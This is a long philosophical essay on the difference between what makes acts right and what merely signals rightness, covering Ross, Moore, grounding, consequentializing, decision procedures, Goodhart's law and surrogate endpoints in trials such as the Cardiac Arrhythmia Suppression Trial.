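The argument depends heavily on what Euthyphro concedes. He could have said that the gods love certain acts because they are generous, and that the gods' love then makes those acts holy. (In Gay's roughly similar theory, God wills useful acts and thereby makes them obligatory.) The word "because" may also change meaning, from introducing the gods' reason for loving something in one sentence to introducing an explanation of why a description fits in the other. But Socrates' question still stands despite these objections. Even if the gods necessarily love what is holy, two people could agree about which acts are holy and which acts the gods love, and still disagree about which fact explains the other.

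### Ross on right acts and the best results

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930), an Oxford philosopher who admired much of Moore's work, asked a similar question about Moore's own theory that acts are right because they produce the most good. He called this theory ideal utilitarianism because it counts goods other than pleasure.

His chapter "What Makes Right Acts Right?" starts with egoism, the theory that acts are right because they benefit the person who does them. Ross says Plato may have been correct that "the just life profits a man", but that this is irrelevant to whether a just act is right. Even if honest traders always ended up richer than they would have by cheating, a trader would owe his customers the correct change because it is theirs, not because he would profit. Ross adds that a man who acts for his own advantage is acting from self-interest and not from a sense of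 duty. That is true, but it concerns only the man's motive. Ross's better argument is that much of our duty consists in respecting other people's rights and interests, whatever the effect on us.

Moore's theory is harder to dismiss. Ross points out that an ordinary person who keeps a promise usually thinks about having made it, not about the total consequences. Occasionally he will think it right to break one, for example if missing a trivial appointment with a friend would let him prevent a serious accident. Moore would say that he should break it because that does more good. Ross says that he has two *prima facie* duties, to keep his word and to relieve distress, and that the second is more pressing here. A prima facie duty is one that would be a person's actual duty if nothing else about the act mattered morally. Ross thought that such duties also arise from wrongs we have done and favours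 we have received, among other things.

Later in the chapter, Ross asks whether right acts and "optimific" acts, those with the best possible results, always coincide. He took Moore to hold that this is self-evident, as it is that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. To test this, Ross supposes that keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would give 1,001 units to B, to whom he has promised nothing, with all other consequences equally good. Ross denies that it is self-evidently his duty to help B, and thinks that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise. He says the same if the 1,001 units would go to A himself in some form other than the one promised. Even without a promise, he would not think it self-evident that he should give 1,001 units to a very bad man rather than 1,000 to a very good one.

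Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equal, because keeping promises strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking them weakens it. If keeping this promise adds 30 units of good through increased trust, and breaking it takes away 20, then keeping it is worth 1,030 and breaking it only 981. Ross answers that we can always raise the benefit to B. If B would gain 1,051 units, breaking the promise is worth 1,031 after the loss of trust, so the utilitarian must say that we should break it for a single extra unit. Ross also imagines two men dying together alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it won't weaken anyone's trust in promises, but Ross thinks the man who made it is still bound by it.

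He knew of no attempt to prove by deduction that right acts are always optimific. No one could establish it by observation either, because that would require tracing the consequences of a great many acts into an unending future. He considered even a partial survey a waste of time. He thought it would be "interesting but not morally important" if right acts turned out to be optimific, and that we ought to do them even if they did not.

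This last remark needs more support than the numerical cases provide, because they suggest that right acts and optimific acts are not always the same, whereas the remark is about what to think if they always are. Ross relies on a separate claim, that being optimific is not what makes an act right, and he defends it largely by describing how people think. He says we are certain that we have a prima facie duty to keep a promise because it is a promise, and not because of its results. But the reason someone is sure that an act is right need not be the reason it is right, just as a barometer can make a sailor sure of a storm without causing the storm. Moore could say that having made a promise is merely the ordinary person's sign that keeping it will do the most good.

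Ross would reply that a promise, as such, self-evidently creates a prima facie duty. He reports that he genuinely tried to give up this conviction and failed. He admits that he cannot prove it to readers who do not share it and can only ask them to reflect again.

The difficulty arises again in a later exchange described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who defended ideal utilitarianism, imagined that Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin, and that Peter then falls ill and will never play again. Chuck no longer seems bound to replace the string. Ross answered that Chuck and Peter had both understood that the promise would lapse in such a case. The Encyclopedia points out that a utilitarian can explain this understanding, since no good would come of insisting on the promise. Both sides agree about what Chuck may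 do and disagree only about why.

### One property or two?

One could argue that there is nothing to disagree about because there is only one feature, not two. *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics* (Moberger 2019) discusses the principle that properties are identical if and only if they are necessarily coextensive, meaning that the same things have them in every possible case, including cases that the laws of nature rule out. Moberger calls this principle Hume's dictum but does not attribute it to Hume.

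Frank Jackson used this principle in 1998 to argue that rightness is a natural property, and Bart Streumer defended it in 2017. They start from the widely accepted claim that two acts cannot differ in rightness unless they also differ in some natural respect, such as who was hurt. In principle, one could describe every possible right act completely in natural terms and join the descriptions with "or". The result would be extremely long, but it would pick out a natural property that all right acts have and no other act could have. If necessarily coextensive properties are identical, that property is rightness.

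If right acts necessarily produce the most pleasure, and acts that produce the most pleasure are necessarily right, the principle implies that being right and producing the most pleasure are the same property. Producing the most pleasure then cannot be merely a sign of some further property, but it also cannot be what makes acts right, because a property cannot ground itself. A hedonistic utilitarian who wants to say that acts are right *because* they produce the most pleasure therefore has as much reason to resist the principle as Ross does.

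The best-known counterexample comes from geometry. Every closed figure with three sides has three angles, and vice versa, yet having three sides and having three angles seem to be different features. A machine that sorts pieces of card by counting edges would select the same pieces as one that counts corners, but the two machines would respond to different features of each piece. Streumer asks where this would stop. If these are two properties, being a triangle might be a third, and having six half-sides and six half-angles a fourth. Moberger replies that some of these descriptions do not express different ideas. He also doubts that having many properties is a serious problem if they are abstract objects, since anyone who believes in abstract objects presumably already accepts infinitely many integers.

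In Derek Parfit's example from arithmetic, being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of four both belong necessarily to the number two and to nothing else, but they seem to be different facts about it. According to Streumer, both phrases identify a number, so "is the only even prime number" and "is the positive square root of four" ascribe the single property of being two. Moberger answers that "the person who wrote *Convention*" and "the person who wrote *Counterfactuals*" both refer to the philosopher David Lewis, but writing one book is a different property from writing the other. We can also avoid Streumer's objection by saying "an even prime number" and "a positive square root of four", which do not look like names for anything.

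Streumer suspects that people who find such examples convincing are confusing properties with concepts. On his account, we have two ideas of the number two and wrongly suppose that there must be two properties to match them. He may be right, but Moberger fairly asks for independent evidence. Philosophers who think that moral intuitions merely project our emotions usually add an evolutionary explanation of why people would have such intuitions even if they were false. Without a similar explanation, Streumer's suggestion only describes how the intuitions about triangles and numbers could be mistaken.

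These examples make it reasonable to think that necessarily coextensive properties can be distinct, but they are weaker evidence that one can ground the other. Having three angles does not seem to explain why a figure has three sides, or vice versa. Ralf Bader has suggested that a figure is triangular in virtue of having three angles and trilateral in virtue of having three sides, which would give the two properties different grounds. Moberger objects that being triangular just is having three angles, so having three angles cannot be its ground. An ethical theory needs an example in which one property explains the other but is not explained by it.

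### Grounding

One fact can explain another even when neither could hold without the other. The statement that snow is white must be true if snow is white and false if it isn't. But the statement is true because snow is white, not the other way around.

Philosophers now call the relation in such cases *grounding*. Berker (2019), in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, explains it as the kind of "because" that does not refer to a cause, as in "he can't legally vote because he's only eight years old". Given the law, the boy's lacking the vote consists in his being eight. His age does not cause it in the way that frost causes a pipe to burst. Berker credits Kit Fine, Gideon Rosen and Jonathan Schaffer with making grounding a respectable subject again, but he considers the idea as old as philosophy and thinks that Ross was already using it.

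In the technical sense, grounding relates facts. If one fact grounds another, both must obtain. The ground may be full or partial. The fact that a ball is crimson fully grounds the fact that it is red, but only partly grounds the fact that it is red and round. Philosophers also usually assume that two facts cannot ground each other, which gives grounding a direction that coextension lacks.

Berker uses this to separate two versions of the principle of utility. The first is that, necessarily, an action is required if and only if it maximises happiness. The second adds "and because" after "if and only if". Both versions require the same actions in every possible case, but only the second makes maximising happiness the ground of the requirement. The first could be true even if maximising happiness were merely an unfailing sign that an action is required.

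He also gives an example of why the first version is not enough. Suppose that, necessarily, an object is coloured if and only if it is both coloured and extended in space. Saying that a ball is coloured and extended still would not explain why it is coloured.

Streumer could still reply that these differences too belong to our concepts. But he would then have to say the same about many ordinary explanations, including the one about snow. Unless there is some special reason to distrust all of them, one feature may explain another even if neither can occur without the other.

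### Do principles explain anything?

In recent work on moral explanation, philosophers mostly take grounding for granted and ask what general principles add to it. If breaking a promise is prima facie wrong, we might explain why a particular act was prima facie wrong by saying that it broke a promise, or we might add the general principle to that explanation.

Berker thinks the principle adds nothing. If it means only that the two features always go together, it does not explain the wrongness, for the same reason that the rule about coloured objects does not explain the ball's colour. If it means that breaking a promise fully makes an act prima facie wrong, then the broken promise explains the wrongness without the principle. He concludes that principles summarise the explanations of particular acts and are not part of those explanations.

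One possible solution uses Fine's distinction between metaphysical and normative grounding. The broken promise might be a full normative ground, while a full metaphysical ground would also have to include the principle. Berker replies that if the two kinds of grounding are unrelated, it is a mystery why they combine this way. If we connect them by defining a normative ground as one that needs the help of a principle, then the principle of promise-keeping has to refer to itself, which makes the explanation circular.

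In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, Risberg and Fogal (2020) argue that giving principles a role in moral explanation makes better sense of several things people believe about morality, including that acts cannot differ morally without differing in some natural respect. This argument has some force, because if each broken promise made its own act wrong with no help from anything general, we might wonder why every exactly similar act is wrong too. *Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) offers another option, comparing moral principles to generalisations such as "tigers are striped", which are not suited to deciding particular cases.

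Part of the disagreement may come from confusing two questions. *Varieties of Normative Explanation* distinguishes explaining why a particular lie was wrong from explaining why lying in general is wrong, and suggests that the two explanations may work differently. Berker and his critics still agree that something about an act makes it right or wrong. They disagree about whether the full explanation must include a principle, and the difference between a sign and a ground holds either way.

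### Theories that always agree

Some philosophers deliberately construct theories that cannot differ from their rivals on whether any act is right. Douglas Portmore describes the method in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007). The philosopher takes whatever is relevant, under a rival theory, to whether an act is right and treats it as relevant to how good the outcome is. The new theory ranks outcomes accordingly and requires people to bring about the best one available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this consequentializing a theory, and notes that the two theories' verdicts are supposed to be the same, or nearly the same, in every possible world.

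Suppose, for example, Ross holds that his promise to A, worth 1,000 units, binds him unless breaking it would produce more than 1,200 units of good. A consequentialist can count a broken promise as bad in itself, with a value of minus 200. Breaking the promise to give B 1,001 units then has a value of 801, which is less than 1,000, so Ross should keep it. Preventing an accident that would destroy 5,000 units of good has a value of 4,800, so he should break the promise. The two theories agree about this promise however much good breaking it would do. A. C. Ewing and other ideal utilitarians proposed that promise-breaking is bad in itself, or promise-keeping good, partly to accommodate judgements like Ross's.

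Other cases require a bigger change. Someone may think it wrong to break a promise even to prevent two strangers from breaking equally serious promises. If each broken promise has a value of minus 200, breaking one gives a total of minus 200 and keeping it gives minus 400, so the consequentialist must recommend breaking it. To match the rival verdict, the consequentialist can say that from each person's standpoint her own broken promises are worse than other people's, for example by giving hers a value of minus 500. But the best outcome then depends on who is choosing, so this is no longer a theory about the best results for all.

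James Dreier claims that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that gives the same verdict on every act. In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, Paul Hurley argues that the recipe for constructing one fails for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. Either the consequentialist version leaves out something relevant in those theories, so the verdicts differ, or it includes everything and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. The example of the two strangers suggests why this might happen, since we can learn very little about what makes outcomes good from a ranking that can fit any verdict.

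Even if the recipe works for Ross, the resulting theory seems to differ from his about why people should keep their promises. For Ross, the promise itself gives A a claim. For the consequentialist, breaking the promise is wrong because it makes the outcome worse. Anyone who accepts Hume's dictum will say that being right by Ross's theory and having the best outcome on the constructed ranking are one property described in two ways. But we can ask Socrates' question here too. Is breaking the promise wrong because the outcome would be worse, or does the outcome rank lower because breaking the promise is wrong?

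The answer depends on where the ranking comes from. If someone first decided which acts are right and then chose the penalty of 200 to fit, the ranking only records those decisions, and "right because it has the best outcome" explains nothing. If they have an independent reason to think that a broken promise makes the world worse, as Ewing might have said, then the badness of the outcome could explain why the act is wrong, even though the arithmetic is the same.

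Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, objects to textbooks that treat deontology and act-consequentialism as mutually exclusive. On deontological views, including Ross's, some duties do not derive from the goodness of results. Portmore has a good case if we classify theories only by their verdicts. But the two theories of promising remain rivals if we classify them by their accounts of what makes acts right, even though they give the same verdict on every possible act. Schroeder (2017) suggests in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that the more important question is whether we *should* consequentialize a theory, assuming that we can. For a consequentialist who only wants to avoid unwelcome verdicts, matching Ross's verdicts may be reason enough.

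If Dreier is correct, every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent, including theories that contradict each other. The true theory would then have one whether or not results make acts right, so the existence of that equivalent is no reason to believe that they do. Sidgwick's match between praise and pleasure is different because it could have failed to appear, so finding it would be some evidence for hedonism.

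## The standard of rightness and the method of deciding

Moore accused Sidgwick of starting from pleasure's usefulness as a guide to right action and concluding that pleasure is the only good. The converse error is to correctly identify what makes acts right and then conclude that people should aim at it when they choose. This doesn't follow, because aiming at a result can make it harder to achieve. An insomniac has a good night if he sleeps, but if he lies there trying to sleep and keeps checking whether he has managed it, he will stay awake, so he would do better to read a dull book.

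Under utilitarianism's standard of rightness, an act is right if it has the best results. A *decision procedure* is the method a person uses to choose, such as estimating the results of every option or following a few rules. Accepting the standard does not settle which procedure to use.

### From Mill to Bales

Mill's critics complained that nobody can always act from a desire for the general happiness. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, he answered that they "confound the rule of action with the motive of it". A man who pulls a stranger out of a river does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. Mill also answered the complaint that there is no time to calculate an action's effects. Sailors go to sea with an almanac so that they don't have to work out the positions of the stars on deck, and people can likewise rely on what mankind has already learned about the effects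 of lying or theft.

The first answer is about motives and the second is about methods, and a person's motive can vary separately from his method. A lifeguard might work only for the wages and still decide whom to rescue first by estimating how many people he can save.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (book IV, chapter 1), Sidgwick wrote that the end which gives the "criterion of rightness" (he meant the standard) need not be the end people consciously aim at. Mill had mainly defended other motives as permissible. Sidgwick added that if people produce more happiness by acting from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians have a reason to prefer those motives.

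Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used the distinction as a general reply to objections that nobody could follow act-utilitarianism in practice, since it judges each act by its own results. Critics argued that a bystander who stops to compare the results of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him has in effect left him. They also argued that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end.

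Bales replied that these objections are about a decision procedure, whereas act-utilitarianism is usually stated as an account of "right-making characteristics", the features that make acts right. A decision procedure and such an account are logically independent, so right acts could be the ones with the best results even if estimating results were a hopeless way to find them.

Bales discusses a case from Richard Brandt, in which a Frenchman in wartime England wonders whether to obey a government request to heat rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly everyone else will comply, so the war effort won't suffer if he keeps warm. If everyone reasoned like this, the war would be lost. Bales argues that this may discredit the reasoning as a method of deciding, but it doesn't refute the standard of rightness, because if everyone turned up the heating, the Frenchman's premise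 that the war effort won't suffer would be false. He concedes that the theory has a separate problem if it implies that the Frenchman is right to keep warm while everyone else makes the sacrifice.

An ethical theory can be useful even if it gives little direct help with decisions. Bales compares it to physics. Someone in a burning building who tried to work out from his mass whether he would survive a jump would die in the flames, but Newton's laws are still useful because engineers can use them to design a fire escape. Similarly, people can use a true standard to learn what to look for and to test their rules of thumb.

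### A hundred promises

Suppose a man has 100 chances to break a promise, and breaking it would be better in 5 of them. He calculates each time whether to break it, and he breaks 20 promises, 4 of them rightly. Compared with keeping the promise, each of those 4 breaches gains 20 units of good, and each of the other 16 loses 10.

| Agent | Right breaches | Wrong breaches | Right acts in total | Score |
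|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every result in advance | 5 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Always keeps promises | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Calculates | 4 | 16 | 83 | −80 |

The calculator gains 80 units of good by breaking promises when he should and loses 160 by breaking them when he shouldn't. Someone who always keeps promises acts wrongly 5 times and misses 100 units, but still does better by the calculator's own standard.

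The calculator catches 4 of the 5 exceptions, but he is usually mistaken when he thinks he has found one. Because a right breach gains twice as much as a wrong one loses, breaking a promise is worth the risk only if the chance of being right is more than one in three, and his chance is one in five. If he cut his wrong breaches from 16 to 7, he would finish 10 units ahead of the man who always keeps his promises.

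A utilitarian might object that the man calculated badly. If he had known his own record, he would have worked out that each of these breaches could be expected to lose 4 units, and he would have kept his word. This is correct, and it affects how often the standard and the rule conflict. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, distinguishes theories that judge acts by their actual results from theories that judge them by *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If expected value makes acts right, and the man's record is the best evidence he has, then keeping all 20 promises was right, including the 4 he would have done better to break. But he can use his record only if he has one and resists thinking that this case is different.

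Hooker gives several reasons to expect people to calculate badly. They often don't know all their options, or what might come of them. Finding out also takes time and effort. A man who spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles, while wasting 45 minutes a day walking to work, loses more than he could gain from the better bicycle. People also tend to underestimate the harm they do to others when they stand to benefit. And if everyone knew that everyone else would lie or steal whenever a calculation seemed to favour it, they would have little reason to trust one another and would spend much of their time guarding their property. The example of the promises leaves out this loss of trust, so it makes calculating look better than it is.

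According to Hooker, nearly all consequentialists therefore recommend familiar rules against violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking, along with special concern for one's children and friends. He would add an overriding rule to prevent disasters. Suppose one of the calculator's 4 right breaches saves a life and gains 300 units instead of 20. His score rises to 200, which beats the man who never breaks a promise, but someone who breaks a promise only in that obvious emergency scores 300.

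The best decision procedure might be one where none of the acts it leads to is right. Hooker compares two procedures. The first leads to 990 acts with the best possible results and 10 disasters, and the second leads to 1,000 acts that are each slightly worse than the best available. The second may well do more good overall, even though all 1,000 of its acts are wrong by a standard that requires the best results.

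### The paradox of hedonism

The calculator fails because he misjudges the results. Someone who aims at pleasure can fail even if he knows what he would enjoy, because aiming at it changes what he gets. Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism, that the desire for pleasure defeats itself if it is too dominant. A guest who keeps asking himself whether he is enjoying the party has less attention left for the conversation. Friendship adds a second problem, because much of its pleasure comes from caring about the friend, and someone who cares only about his own pleasure cannot have that.

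In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) calls the paradox of hedonism practical rather than logical. He distinguishes *subjective hedonism*, the view that people should try to work out what will make them happiest and act on it whenever they can, from *objective hedonism*, the view that they should do what will in fact make them happiest, even if that means not thinking about their happiness. The paradox is a problem only for subjective hedonism.

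In Railton's example, a competitive tennis player learns that his obsession with winning is spoiling his game. He trains himself to care about the play itself, and he plays better. He can still admit to himself that he wants to win, and he would have abandoned the experiment if his results had got worse. Railton thinks a hedonist could learn to care about his friends in much the same way.

But Railton admits that this may not go far enough. The happiest people may be those who would knowingly give up some happiness for other things. A hedonist would then have a reason to stop believing in hedonism altogether. Railton points out that even this would not refute objective hedonism as a standard, because the hedonist would be changing his beliefs to meet it.

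### Railton's husband

Railton then turns from happiness to morality. John, a model husband, explains his devotion to his wife, Anne, by saying that people should help each other when they are well placed to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne, who would like him to look after her because she is Anne, might reasonably be hurt.

Juan, another husband in the article, looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. But he also thinks people can't always put their own families first, and he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life did more harm than good. Railton calls someone like Juan a *sophisticated consequentialist*. *The Alienation Objection* describes such a person as committed to an objectively consequentialist life without being especially concerned to think like a consequentialist.

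Suppose Linda is unhappy, and Juan pays for an extra trip to see her, although the money would have done more good if he had donated it for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that the trip may be wrong. But if Juan were the kind of man who could easily stay away, he might love Linda less and do less good over his life as a whole. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, makes a similar point by applying the test of utility to motives. His art lover stays in Chartres cathedral longer than is strictly best, but would have enjoyed the visit much less if he had cared more about maximising utility.

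Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that Railton misplaces the problem. They think it lies less in Juan's motives than in the condition that governs his relationship, which is that he would leave if staying were no longer compatible with doing the most good.

Railton argued that even real commitments are conditional. A man devoted to his wife and child cannot put both first if their interests conflict, and this does not make his love for either a mere means. That seems right, but it does not fully answer the objection, since Juan's condition could end his marriage for reasons that have nothing to do with Linda. Railton himself says it probably matters what a commitment is conditional on. Still, Linda might prefer a husband who would leave her to prevent a catastrophe to one who would let it happen.

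### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking that people use on different occasions. At the intuitive level, they follow fairly simple principles that their upbringing has made second nature. At the critical level, they work out which principles it would be best to have. They also need critical thinking when their principles conflict.

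Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could therefore do all his moral thinking at the critical level. He would be the agent in the table who knows every result. Ordinary people fall well short of this, so the man with 100 promises should keep his word without calculating and, when he has time to think, consider whether his habits are good.

*Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston 2014) treats Hare and Railton as defending the same kind of view, indirect utilitarianism, though Hare was mainly concerned with how people think and Railton with what motivates them. Hare's view leaves people to judge when to switch between intuitive and critical thinking. The calculator could have treated each of his 20 breaches as a special case that called for critical thinking, and he would have been wrong 16 times.

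### Stocker and Williams

Michael Stocker objected to the division itself in *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), whose title uses "schizophrenia" loosely to mean a split between a person's reasons and motives. He imagined a hospital patient who is grateful for a visit from Smith until Smith makes clear he came out of duty. To be a good friend, Smith would have to act from friendship, and then the reasons his theory gives would not be what moves him. Stocker thought a good life requires harmony between what people value and why they act.

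Non-utilitarians face this problem too. Railton describes Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a depression and explains that Lisa deserved it after all Lisa had done for her. Helen talks about duties and fairness rather than results, yet Lisa might find her almost as chilly as Anne finds John.

Railton's reply to the split is that Juan can understand his own motives and approve of them. *The Alienation Objection* also describes a more direct reply, in which a utilitarian's motivation already includes concern for particular people. The general good consists of the good of individuals, so someone who cares about it can care about Anne for her own sake. This makes John's motives look less cold, but it doesn't explain why he should care more about Anne than about a stranger. To care more about her, he still needs Juan's kind of love, which does not come from the standard. The resulting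 split seems harmless as long as he can think about the standard without losing that love.

Bernard Williams worried about cases in which people cannot accept utilitarianism as the standard of rightness while using another method to decide what to do. If promises have the best results when people believe they must keep them regardless of results, a utilitarian may have a reason to hide his theory from them. Sidgwick accepted that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that rules by a theory its subjects don't know.

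He thought putting both of Hare's levels into one mind doesn't remove the difficulty. In the evening, the man with 100 promises regards his honesty as a useful device. The next morning, he is supposed to find deceiving a friend unthinkable. If he remembers the evening's thoughts, his honesty may weaken, and if he has to forget them, he is hiding his morality from himself.

Railton answers that a requirement to make moral principles public would beg the question, since consequentialists judge teaching a theory by its results, like any other act. This defends the truth of the standard but will not reassure readers who dislike the governors' secrecy. A better answer for them is that secrecy is often unnecessary. The man with 100 promises can tell everyone, including himself, that he keeps his word because he is bad at spotting exceptions. Knowing this would probably make him more careful. Williams's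 objection applies only where understanding the reason for a rule makes people worse at following it, and psychologists would have to determine how often that happens.

### Hooker on rules without a part in rightness

Hooker agrees that act-consequentialists can consistently recommend rules while denying that rules help to make acts right, but he finds the combination hard to believe. Suppose a manager asks an employee whether she left early yesterday. She did, but she is confident that the truth will annoy the manager and that a lie would go undetected, so lying has the higher expected value. Under the recommended rules, she should still be honest, because there is no disaster to prevent. Yet if she is honest, she acts wrongly according to act-consequentialism, the same theory used to justify following those rules.

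Act-consequentialists usually separate the question of whether to blame someone from the question of whether she acted wrongly, and say that people should blame her only if doing so would do the most good. Hooker replies that this view might make it appropriate to blame someone who followed the recommended procedure *and* did the right act. He suggests that act-consequentialists could instead reserve blame for people who do wrong without an adequate excuse, and perhaps count following the procedure as an excuse.

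That excuse works well for honest mistakes. Few people would blame a doctor who prescribes the drug that the evidence favours to a patient with an undetectable allergy. The employee's case is harder because she can see that lying would be better. An act-consequentialist could say that she should be the sort of person who doesn't lie even then, since people who make exceptions whenever they feel this confident usually end up like the calculator. This justifies her character, but her honest answer is still wrong by the act-consequentialist standard.

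Hooker prefers to change the standard. According to *rule-consequentialism*, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the rules whose widespread acceptance would have the best expected results. The employee is then right to tell the truth, and the rule against lying is part of the reason. In *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics*, J. J. C. Smart (1973) calls this kind of view "rule worship". If a rule matters because it makes people happier, he asks why anyone should follow it when they know that breaking it would do more good.

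Hooker answers by defending rule-consequentialism as the impartial principle that best fits people's considered beliefs about right and wrong, so it need not rest on a commitment to producing the most good. But this defence cannot persuade Smart, who wants the most good and distrusts many of those beliefs. They disagree about whether an act can be wrong even if the person who chose it decided as people ought to. Bales's distinction shows only that it is consistent to say it can.

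### Aiming at a sign

Whether a feature is worth aiming at depends on how well people can detect it, how much harm their mistakes do, and how aiming at it affects them. These considerations don't determine whether the feature makes acts right. If act-utilitarianism is true, an act is right because it has the best results, yet the calculator who aimed at the best results finished 80 units behind. On the same theory, keeping a promise is only a sign that an act is right. That sign is misleading in 5 of the 100 cases, but the calculator would still have done better by following it.

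Harbour pilots steer by leading lights, a pair of lights on shore that line up when a ship is in the deep channel. The lights do not make the water deep, but a pilot who ignored them and judged the depth by looking at the surface would be more likely to run aground. Keeping the lights in line is a good target because he can do it only by moving the ship. If he could move the lights, it would be a poor target, because he could line them up while the ship was in shallow water.

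## Predicting a good outcome and producing one

Acting on a regularity in economic policy can change it, whereas a pilot who steers by leading lights doesn't change how they line up with the channel. Before 1971, the amount of money people in Britain held seemed to depend in a stable way on their incomes and on interest rates. The monetary authorities hoped to use this relationship to control the growth of money by changing interest rates. Under a policy they adopted in 1971, money grew much faster than the relationship predicted.

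In *Problems of monetary management*, Goodhart (1975) looked back on this policy as an adviser to the Bank of England and called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". He remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone relies on it to control events. People now call this remark Goodhart's law. In Radix UK's *Big data*, he observes that he is better known for this "throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious academic articles.

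Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine regularities, not chance correlations, and that these regularities depend heavily on the institutions of the time. For example, if the authorities restrict one kind of bank deposit, banks can offer another kind that suits their customers just as well but does not count towards the total, so the total falls while people spend as much as before.

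Later writers made the law more general. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to any metric that people optimize so heavily that optimizing it further is useless or harmful. Strathern's version brings to mind people who manipulate a measure, such as teachers who teach to the test, but a measure can also fail when nobody manipulates it. The clearest examples come from medicine.

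### Three causal structures

A measure may predict an outcome because the two share a cause, because the measure causes the outcome, or because it is part of the outcome.

| Structure | Example | What happens if someone changes the measure directly |
|---|---|---|
| Measure ← shared cause → outcome | Smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer | Scrubbing off the stains leaves the risk of cancer as it was |
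| Measure → outcome | High blood pressure causes strokes | Lowering the pressure prevents some strokes |
| Measure is part of the outcome | Being able to walk further is part of getting better after heart failure | The patient is better off in that respect, whatever happens in others |

One thing can strongly predict another entirely because they share a cause. Suppose 1,000 people have survived a heart attack, half with a large scar on the heart and half with a small one. Of those with large scars, 80% have frequent extra heartbeats and 12% die within a year. Of those with small scars, 20% have frequent extra beats and 2% die within a year. Suppose also that the extra beats do no harm, so people with the same size of scar run the same risk with or without them. Then 50 of the 500 people with frequent extra beats will die within a year, compared with 20 of the other 500.

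A drug that suppressed the extra beats would leave the scars in place, so 50 people in the first group would still die. A doctor who saw only these totals might expect the drug to reduce those deaths to 20. The extra beats would still help doctors decide whom to watch closely.

Even when a measure does cause the outcome, the result of changing it depends on the method, because few treatments change only one thing. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) described an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering diets, drugs and hormones. On average, these treatments reduced cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but they increased deaths from other causes by 24%, so overall mortality rose by 1%. By contrast, in a Scandinavian trial, the drug simvastatin reduced cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

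Improving one part of an outcome can likewise make the rest worse. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, enabled patients to exercise more, which is a benefit in itself and not just a sign of one. But in a trial, 29% of the patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% of those on a placebo. A patient might reasonably accept some extra risk to walk upstairs again, but would need to know about the risk first.

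### The arrhythmia trial

Many people have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. According to Fleming and DeMets, people with these arrhythmias have almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the irregular beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had established that suppressing the beats saved lives.

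The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was designed to find out. Doctors at 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms. In the first phase, patients and doctors knew which drug was being taken. Only patients whose extra beats responded went on to the main phase. There, the investigators randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the first phase and 1,727 of them (75%) had gone on to the main phase.

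The trial was an unusually good test of what happens when doctors target a sign, because the drugs had already suppressed extra beats in everyone who entered the main phase. A bad result would not simply mean that the drugs had failed to suppress them. The investigators followed the patients for an average of 10 months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
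| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

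The trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the investigators changed the protocol to try to enrol people at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. They stopped this part early as well. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

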